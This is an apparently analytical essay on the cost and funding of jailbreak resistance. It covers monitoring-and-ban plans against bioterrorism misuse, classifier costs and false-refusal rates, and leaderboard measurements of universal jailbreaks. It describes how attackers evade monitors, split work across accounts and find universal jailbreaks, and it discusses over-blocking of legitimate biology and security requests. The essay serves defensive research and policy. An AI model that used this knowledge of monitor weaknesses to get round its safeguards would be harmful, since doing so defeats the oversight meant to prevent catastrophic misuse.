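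The hardest objection for a funder is that outsiders may not be able to fill the gaps they find. The missing $140 million in the example is mostly for work inside the company, on its own model and with its own traffic, which a foundation can't do without the company's cooperation. If the company expects a grant for the third step, it also has a reason to say that it was always going to stop at the second. And a grant can't make a developer act on a jailbreak that it has left off its roadmap. Minimum standards and liability put pressure on the company directly, which is why economists often recommend them for this kind of problem.

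Outsiders have more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards of a leading open-weight model. FAR.AI is offering $2 million in grants for research on making these models safer, and researchers can do much of this work without asking a developer for access. The developers still decide whether to use the results in their next model.

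## The view that misuse is better handled without highly robust models

People who hold the third position think an AI company can stop skilled attackers even if those attackers can break its model, whereas people who hold the first two mostly assume it can't. A company that runs its model on its own servers can read the requests, find out who sent them and cut off anyone who seems dangerous. If these measures work well enough, the service can meet the adversarial-grade standard even though the model only meets the product-grade one, and neither companies nor donors would need to pay for a highly robust model.

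### A plan for biology

The most detailed version of this view began as a reply to O'Gara's 2023 essay. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with almost all of the essay but thought it underestimated the alternatives to robustness. He expanded the reply into Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which assumes that models are no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 and Claude 2.

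Greenblatt imagines a small group of would-be bioterrorists who aren't top experts. They get stuck, ask the model for advice, and get stuck again. They would need at least hundreds of requests, and each one gives the company another chance to notice them. His plan has five main parts:

1. The company leaves dangerous biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, out of the main model's training data, and checks that the model is bad at it.
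2. People who need this knowledge use a second model, after proving who they are with something like a passport. They pay perhaps five times the normal price, which helps cover the cost of the checks.
3. Several automated monitors look for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking in the requests and answers.
4. Biology experts read the requests that the monitors find most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total.
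5. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and tells the FBI. It also bans anyone who attempts a jailbreak.

The bans are important because they stop attackers from learning by trial and error. Attackers may not find out that a monitor has flagged them until they lose the account, and they need a second identity to open another. Greenblatt would test the plan with red teams that include experts in both biology and language models. The plan passes if the teams can't make about 50 varied bioterrorism requests without a very high chance of detection.

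### One catch is enough

Suppose the experts have time to read only 0.1% of requests, and a competent attacker's dangerous request has a 5% chance of being among them. A project that needs 100 requests escapes notice with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the company catches it 99.4% of the time. This is the formula for repeated attempts with the roles reversed, because the company needs to catch only one of the 100 requests.

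The answer depends heavily on how many requests the project needs and how many groups attempt it. The table extends Greenblatt's calculation to other cases, including one with 200 independent groups.

| Requests needed | Chance of catching one group | Chance that at least one of 200 groups escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 70% |
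| 200 | 99.996% | 0.7% |

Greenblatt admits that a model's answers might be so good that just 1 to 30 requests would be dangerous. He doubts that so few requests would help much with bioterrorism, but says he isn't a biosecurity expert. If he is wrong, the plan needs much better monitors.

He also considers what would happen if more than 200 people tried. Once the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company would have to close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. This could help a lot, because if 200 groups started at once, reviewers would catch about ten on the first request, long before anyone reached the hundredth. But the reviewers would have to work quickly, and the company would have to be willing to close a service that legitimate biologists pay for.

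Better monitors would also help. If they caught 10% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, the chance that at least one of 200 groups completed 100 requests would fall from 70% to about 0.5%. So some robustness work is valuable even under this plan, although the plan can tolerate monitors that miss nine dangerous requests out of ten.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that each request has an independent 5% chance of detection. An attacker who finds a method the monitors never notice can use it for all 100 requests. Suppose half the groups have such a method, and the monitors catch the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 5% per request, but the company now catches only about half the groups instead of 99.4%. The rule about FBI investigations won't stop the rest, because nobody is investigating them. Greenblatt hopes that several different monitors, and bans for people who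 test them, will make such a method very hard to find. That seems plausible, but it needs testing, and he says he would welcome research showing that the plan works or fails.

### The price of human review

O'Gara replied that the plan still relies on automated monitors. If attackers can fool them, the company has to accept more risk or pay people to read more requests. O'Gara estimated the cost of having people read every request.

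A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. If a subscriber makes 300 requests a month and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the 75 minutes of review cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75, nearly the whole subscription, at $15 an hour. O'Gara also used Google Search as a guide to how large an AI service might become. At one cent each, reviewing about 3 trillion searches a year would cost $30 billion, or roughly two-thirds of O'Gara's estimate of the profit from search. O'Gara thought a safety-minded company might pay this much but others would strongly resist.

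Monitors that could reliably clear 99% of requests would cut costs by 99%. But O'Gara pointed out that attacks often beat detection systems in 50% or even 100% of attempts.

Greenblatt answered that the monitors don't have to be nearly that reliable, because they only have to include 5% of dangerous requests in the 0.1% of requests that people read. He also suspected that the high success rates came from tests in which attackers could keep trying. O'Gara accepted that bans would probably help a lot and that Claude 2 could likely meet the 5% requirement already, but worried that attacks would improve, especially against models that accept images.

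Greenblatt seems to be right about the cost. If reviewers read 0.1% of requests, they would read about one every three months from a user who sends 300 a month. Even if a specialist earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each, the average cost is $3 a month per user. That is a lot for a $20 subscription, but a specialist biology service could afford it.

The plan may make safety much cheaper, but it doesn't remove the externality, and the company still has to choose to pay. Greenblatt wrote that it was unclear whether companies would take these measures by default.

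### Harm that the model can't see

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that people could easily misuse even a model that nobody could jailbreak, because the model has no information about how they will use its answers. A phishing email, for example, may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

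They say much the same about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary bioengineering. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think a company can identify a malicious account afterwards much more easily than it can build safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together, and sometimes at the attack that followed.

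Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for sexual abuse images of children, because such images are harmful whatever the user does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless.

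Their argument also creates a problem for Greenblatt. If a dangerous request looks like ordinary biology, his monitors and expert reviewers may not recognise it either. They have more information than the model, including the user's identity and earlier requests, but a patient attacker with a real laboratory job might still look harmless.

People who held this view were right that strict safeguards would block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company later made its safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, but still sent questions about life sciences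 research to its weaker Opus models.

Defences outside the model also cost money, and often someone other than the AI company pays for them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of this cost, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but say there is no legal way to make them. A funder who accepts their argument may have less reason to pay for robust models and more reason to pay for defences such as better email security.

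### What companies do now

OpenAI and Anthropic already use parts of this approach. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single biology answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated help. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make repeated help difficult to get. Anthropic aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

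OpenAI can apply stricter refusals to risky accounts, watch them more closely, or ban them. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because legitimate security research can look like an attack. It also recognises that attackers can split harmful work between accounts or take over a trusted account. Anthropic says that people who train competing models by extracting its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

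Identity checks make fake accounts harder to open, but most users don't face them. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for government identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing the checks for only "a few use cases".

The companies check more carefully when someone wants fewer restrictions. At first, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI tried to make its tools more widely available for defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Individuals who want trusted access to OpenAI's models must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also have a physical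 security key, and OpenAI generally reserves the highest level of access for approved organisations.

This access makes a big difference to what the model will do. In one OpenAI test, which involved proving that software flaws were exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with reduced ones. OpenAI currently offers reduced safeguards on Astra only at the highest level.

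But the companies' approach differs from Greenblatt's plan, which would keep dangerous biology out of the model that everyone can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, which is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguard classifiers can therefore get Mythos's abilities without applying for access. Restricting access to Mythos lets Anthropic be stricter with the public, but Anthropic still needs robust safeguards on Fable.

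Greenblatt expected this problem with cybercrime, because he thought companies probably couldn't keep hacking ability out of their main models. But he argued that they could tolerate more mistakes there, because thousands of people already hack for a living and AI would mainly make their work cheaper. It might also take more than 100,000 requests to cause $100 million of damage, which is less than $1,000 per request.

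This estimate now looks out of date. With little human input beyond the initial request, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on a test version in 29 hours. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. One request can now start work that might once have taken hundreds of requests. Monitors can check what the model does as it works, so they have more chances to notice misuse, but a person who reads the record the next day may be too late to stop it. Automatic blocking and its robustness therefore matter more than they did in Greenblatt's plan.

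Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy somewhat. Greenblatt thought companies should tell users not to expect privacy when they use powerful models. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. After customer feedback, it announced a system that lets businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. It also let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention until the system was ready. A bank that reviews its own data can probably catch a rogue employee, but a company that is itself planning an attack won't report what it finds.

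### Where the plan doesn't apply

Monitoring and bans stop working once a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the company can't read their requests or cut off their access. Greenblatt says his approach doesn't help at all with published weights. He suggests that companies shouldn't publish models that make bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until the world has strong enough defences against such weapons. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights.

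Even on a company's own servers, the plan gets more complicated if customers can train the model further, because they may give it knowledge the monitors lack. Greenblatt suggests companies could offer this further training only under large corporate contracts. Identity checks on users also do little about prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

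## How the cost of jailbreak resistance rises

In the invented example of a company's safety spending, each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before. What outside funding could achieve depends on whether real costs rise that fast.

Measuring how the cost of jailbreak resistance rises requires knowing how hard a model is to break and what its developer gave up to make it that hard. Testers measure resistance by the hours, queries, computing or dollars an attacker needs. Developers spend computing and staff time to increase it, and their customers get more false refusals and a less useful product. No published study has all of these numbers for the same model.

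### What an attacker has to spend

Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break in. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts counts both as failures, although the second took ten times the effort.

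They measure effort by counting the arithmetic operations in all the model runs that an attack needs. Running L tokens (pieces of text) through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. Let R(λ) be the share of harmful requests that an attack has broken within λ attempts, and C(λ) the average number of operations it has used per request by then. Their main measure is the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least 50%.

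In tests of ten small open-weight models against three known attacks, more training didn't always increase resistance. One model, Tulu 3, is available at four stages of its training. The first round of fine-tuning raised the computation needed for the least demanding attack from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations. The next two rounds lowered it to 40.9 and then 25.7, so the finished model took about half as much computation to break as it had after the first round. Extra safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, increased the computation needed for two of the attacks by 16% and 43%. But the third attack reached a 50% success rate on the safety-trained version, which it had never done on the ordinary one.

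This measure can make a bigger model look harder to attack even if it is no more resistant, because a bigger model takes more operations to run. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two models whose sizes differed by a factor of 14, one attack took 20 times as many operations on the larger model. The least compute-intensive attack, which an attacker with a choice would use, took only 2.8 times as many. The results provide little evidence of how hard it is to break a well-defended commercial service, because these models had no safeguard classifiers around them and running either of the two less compute-intensive attacks on 200 requests took an hour or less on a single chip.

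Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, trying 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each. They estimated that finding one universal jailbreak this way cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled attacker would probably pay much less, because 77% of the combinations picked by specialists were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones.

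The figure of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is only a lower bound, because Timm and colleagues' search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The real cost might be $15,000 or $15 million. The leaderboard therefore gives fairly good cost estimates for weak models but almost none for strong ones, where they would matter most for the adversarial-grade standard.

### What Anthropic paid

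The best public record of a developer's costs concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are safeguard classifiers trained on artificial examples that Anthropic generates from a written set of rules (the "constitution"). The rules in the published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which averages slightly more than one refusal a month for a subscriber who makes 300 requests.

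Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes that Anthropic made to this design.

The 2025 version used one classifier for the question and another that saw only the answer, so testers could find answers that looked harmless without the question. The first change was to replace this pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the pair.

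The second change added a first-stage classifier, about a third as large as the main one, which read everything and passed on only the most suspicious 10% or so. It could flag too much, because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic also switched to newer underlying models and improved its software. Altogether, the new system used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so much of the saving came from general progress rather than the two-stage design.

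The third change replaced the first screen with a probe. A probe is a simple calculation on the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway as it writes. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe runs on every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines both scores, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

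Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each system answer eight dangerous questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack drew answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
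|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first screen added | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe as first screen | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system costs 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier, which was the most expensive system. The saving over the old pair of classifiers is about 29-fold. If that pair cost as much to run as the original 2025 version, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

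When Anthropic rebuilt the old design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before any of the three changes. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, but 0.05% is still one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

### How much more robust it got

The final system went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

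One vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the final system were no better than the old pair and the queries were independent, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced half the questions, changed the rewards and protected different models in different rounds. The evidence that the system got much cheaper is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got more robust, though it probably did both.

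A footnote in the paper reports that the bounty testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the version with the cheap first screen, but that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty is useful evidence of what people will do for its maximum payment of $35,000, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could spend much more.

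Breaking the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. But a developer can't count on this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak found by the company's automated testing barely lowered the model's success rate on hacking tasks, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With blocking on, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added more safeguards.

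The costs in the table exclude labor. The Anthropic paper has 29 authors, all at the company, and doesn't report how many hours they worked. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. A large company can spread these costs over hundreds of millions of users, while a small one faces similar costs with far fewer users, though it can skip some of the research by copying a published design.

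### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

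This is real progress in one of the best-defended areas. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric" and reports that, for one model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Seven hours of an expert's time is also inexpensive. The Star reports that the institute's staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, so seven hours costs about £600 for someone on that salary who works 1,700 hours a year. Most attackers lack the skill, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

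Davies found that smarter models don't resist attacks much better. Differences in models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Newer versions can also improve unevenly. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the four other areas they tested.

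In 2026, jailbreaks for hacking requests still took little time to find. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that took six hours in the spring worked on every malicious cyber request the company had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the 700,000 hours of automated search and more than a month of testing by four outside firms. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected to find more.

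OpenAI's spending may still have strengthened its defences. The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts immediately, which real attackers can't do. The testers have also improved. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. A defence that today's team can break in six hours might have taken the same people days to break two years ago, but nobody has published that comparison.

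### What customers lose

A developer can increase jailbreak resistance somewhat without inventing anything, by making its classifiers stricter. Anthropic uses a "safety margin", which means its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Widening the margin makes them more likely to catch dangerous requests, but they also block more harmless ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a much wider margin than in any earlier launch. In biology, where it thought misuse could be catastrophic, it blocked almost all requests.

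OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

An invented example shows why making an already strict classifier slightly stricter can block many more harmless requests. Suppose a classifier gives each biology request a suspicion score. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of dangerous requests follow another of the same width, centred higher. The centres are four standard deviations apart with an older classifier and five apart with a newer one. The developer blocks every request that scores above a threshold, and lowers the threshold to miss fewer dangerous requests.

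| Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked, older classifier | Harmless requests blocked, newer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 10% |

Reducing the share of harmful requests the older classifier misses from 10% to 1% means blocking about 4% more of the harmless requests, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% means blocking another 13%. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so lowering the cut-off blocks more and more ordinary biology requests.

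Real attackers make this worse by searching for dangerous requests that get low scores. The share of dangerous requests missed in ordinary traffic may therefore be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could get through.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Newer classifiers can reduce the false refusals needed for a given level of jailbreak resistance, but at any one time, each higher level still requires more of them than the last, as either column of the invented example shows. People who say robustness is getting easier to achieve and people who say more robustness is difficult can therefore both be right. With the newer classifier, a company that accepts missing 1% of dangerous requests sees its false refusals fall from 4.7% to 0.37%, but one that wants to miss only 0.01% still has to block a tenth of its harmless biology requests.

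The evidence for the second claim is good. Anthropic's final system used far less computing power than its exchange classifier, and its measured vulnerability rate was no higher.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly thin. The closest example of a single extra step with the technology of the time is the exchange classifier, which roughly halved the vulnerability rate for 50% more computing. That is a smaller increase than the invented company's, whose total spending tripled from $5 million to $15 million when it took the second step. But one step doesn't show whether the next would have cost more, and neither do the four systems in Anthropic's table, because Anthropic built them at different times with different technology. The trade-off with false refusals is a better reason to think costs rise, but Anthropic hasn't published the numbers behind its safety margin.

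The level of safety a company needs can also rise as its models improve. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, which Anthropic gave as its reason for keeping a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. So the cost of a fixed level of safety can fall every year while the total cost of making a model safe enough stays the same or rises.

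### What the three positions make of this

Those who trust companies to do this work can point out that Anthropic developed these defences itself. It also had commercial reasons to keep computing costs and refusals low, since it pays for the computing and refusals inconvenience its customers. If strong classifiers now add less than 1% to computing costs and refuse one request in 2,000, a company that wants to look responsible has little reason to leave them out.

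People who think companies stop too early can reply that lower prices don't close the gap. If every step in the invented funding example became 40 times cheaper, the company would take four steps instead of two, but society would want eight instead of five. The gap would grow from three steps to four, although the missing steps would cost only $30 million in total instead of $140 million. This favours outside funding, because the money would go much further. But the example overstates this advantage, because only the computing cost fell 40-fold, not the cost of staff time or false refusals.

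Anthropic's testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but they had permission to keep trying. A stranger who sent thousands of suspicious requests about nerve agents to a monitored service would probably lose the account long before finding anything. Moderate resistance may therefore be enough if the company watches for repeated failed attempts and bans the accounts making them. This approach is weaker against an attacker who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else and so doesn't need to make those attempts.

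### Data that would settle it

A developer could test one model on the same day with its safeguards at several levels of strictness. Independent teams would attack each version with fixed budgets of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, and report both failed and successful attempts. The developer would publish the computing cost and false refusals for each version, separately for fields such as biology and security research, and estimate the staff time. The results would show how each of these rises as the model becomes harder to jailbreak, but only at one point in time. To measure the change over time, the same teams would have to attack old and new models with the same tools, and then attack both again with the best tools available that year.

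Testing costs more as models become more resistant to jailbreaks. If testers find no vulnerabilities in n independent queries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.001 per thousand, a fifth of what Anthropic measured for its final system, they would need about 3 million queries without a success. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, that would take roughly 26,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. Each further halving of the rate would double the testing needed to show it, regardless of what the improvement itself cost.

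## Whether companies already go beyond what users ask for

Safeguards meant to stop models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks are a good test of whether companies go beyond what users ask for, because ordinary users gain little from them and often complain about them. A company that only wanted satisfied customers would train its model to refuse obvious requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, and do nothing more.

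Company statements are weak evidence of which companies go further. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to refuse requests that would help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and testing it against jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar aims, but their results are very different.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

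The best public comparison is FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Attackers can combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

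Every combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination had to succeed on at least 75% of the 72 to count as a universal jailbreak.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's choices included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

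The published costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and some of the jailbreaks may be near-copies. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one in each domain. Outside biology, this was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

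For Fable 5 and Sol, Timm and colleagues could only give a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, about $14,200 per domain. They found none in a random sample of 1,000 combinations. If three in every thousand combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so they can be 95% confident that the true share is lower. An attacker who picks combinations at random would therefore have to try at least 330 or so on average, which gives the $14,200 bound. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol. It also doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method than random search.

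Without a jailbreak, all four models look fairly safe. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times, in case asking again would work. Grok answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Fable answered none. An ordinary customer would struggle to tell which models are well defended.

### The exception for biology

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each company's systems blocked these plain requests before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's systems blocked all of them. The table shows the block rates for the other three models and the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in Gemini and Grok. Each percentage is the average across the two halves of the request set.

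| Domain | Sol: blocked | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost to break | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 90% | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |

Google and xAI also go beyond what users ask for, but mainly in biology. Google knows how to block dangerous requests and can afford to do it, yet in July it wasn't blocking any of the test's requests about hacking or explosives. A lack of money or knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for Gemini's weaknesses. Google may have judged that only biology was dangerous enough to justify the false refusals that blocking causes.

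Blocking requests in advance isn't the only defence. Sol's systems let through almost all the chemical requests, and the model still withstood every attack.

Some differences in safety come from settings that customers can't see. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Reasoning usually takes longer and costs more, so a business may choose the faster version and get weaker safeguards without knowing it.

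### What the leaderboard misses

The lack of adaptive attacks matters most for the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their GPT-5.6 tests. The experts had information that real attackers wouldn't have.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks that human reviewers found. But nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so these universal jailbreaks may be less useful to a criminal than they sound.

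A model can also give serious help without a universal jailbreak. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. In under 12 hours, each produced a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO needed only one plan from each, which is much easier to get than a method that works on three quarters of requests. The tests also probably came before Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

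All four companies have released newer models since July. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but the newer figures available come from firms that sell security services. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its estimates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google still seems to be behind, though these figures count individual answers, not universal jailbreaks.

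xAI may have caught up faster. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) placed Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 has since reached third place in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. If that reflects a real improvement, xAI needed only months to make it, which would fit FAR.AI's claim that the necessary defences already exist. But the same ranking puts Fable 5.1 seventh, behind the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, so it may not measure the same thing as FAR.AI's tests.

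### A model that only refuses when asked politely

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company stopping at the product-grade standard. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested its Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain and left it nearly as capable as normal.

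One of these attacks took about 15 minutes of effort, because someone had already posted it on social media for use against an earlier DeepSeek model and it worked unchanged on the new one. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft dangerous requests for their leaderboard.

Struppek and colleagues attacked a DeepSeek model through the company's own service. DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, but it could have added a filter to the service. It had apparently left a publicly known weakness open.

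Some customers prefer weaker safeguards. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks* advertises a version of the model to people who build security tools. Fireworks, which sells access to open models, reports that safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 from completing its set of hacking tasks, while the DeepSeek model produced a result that Fireworks could check on 97% of them. This is marketing, but it suggests that strict safeguards can lose a company legitimate business.

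Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the journalist Will Knight that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. If he is right, Anthropic's extra effort protects the public mainly from misuse that its models could enable but less protected models couldn't.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards it knew would frustrate people. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Its 30-day data storage requirement "carries real costs for us with customers", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

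The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

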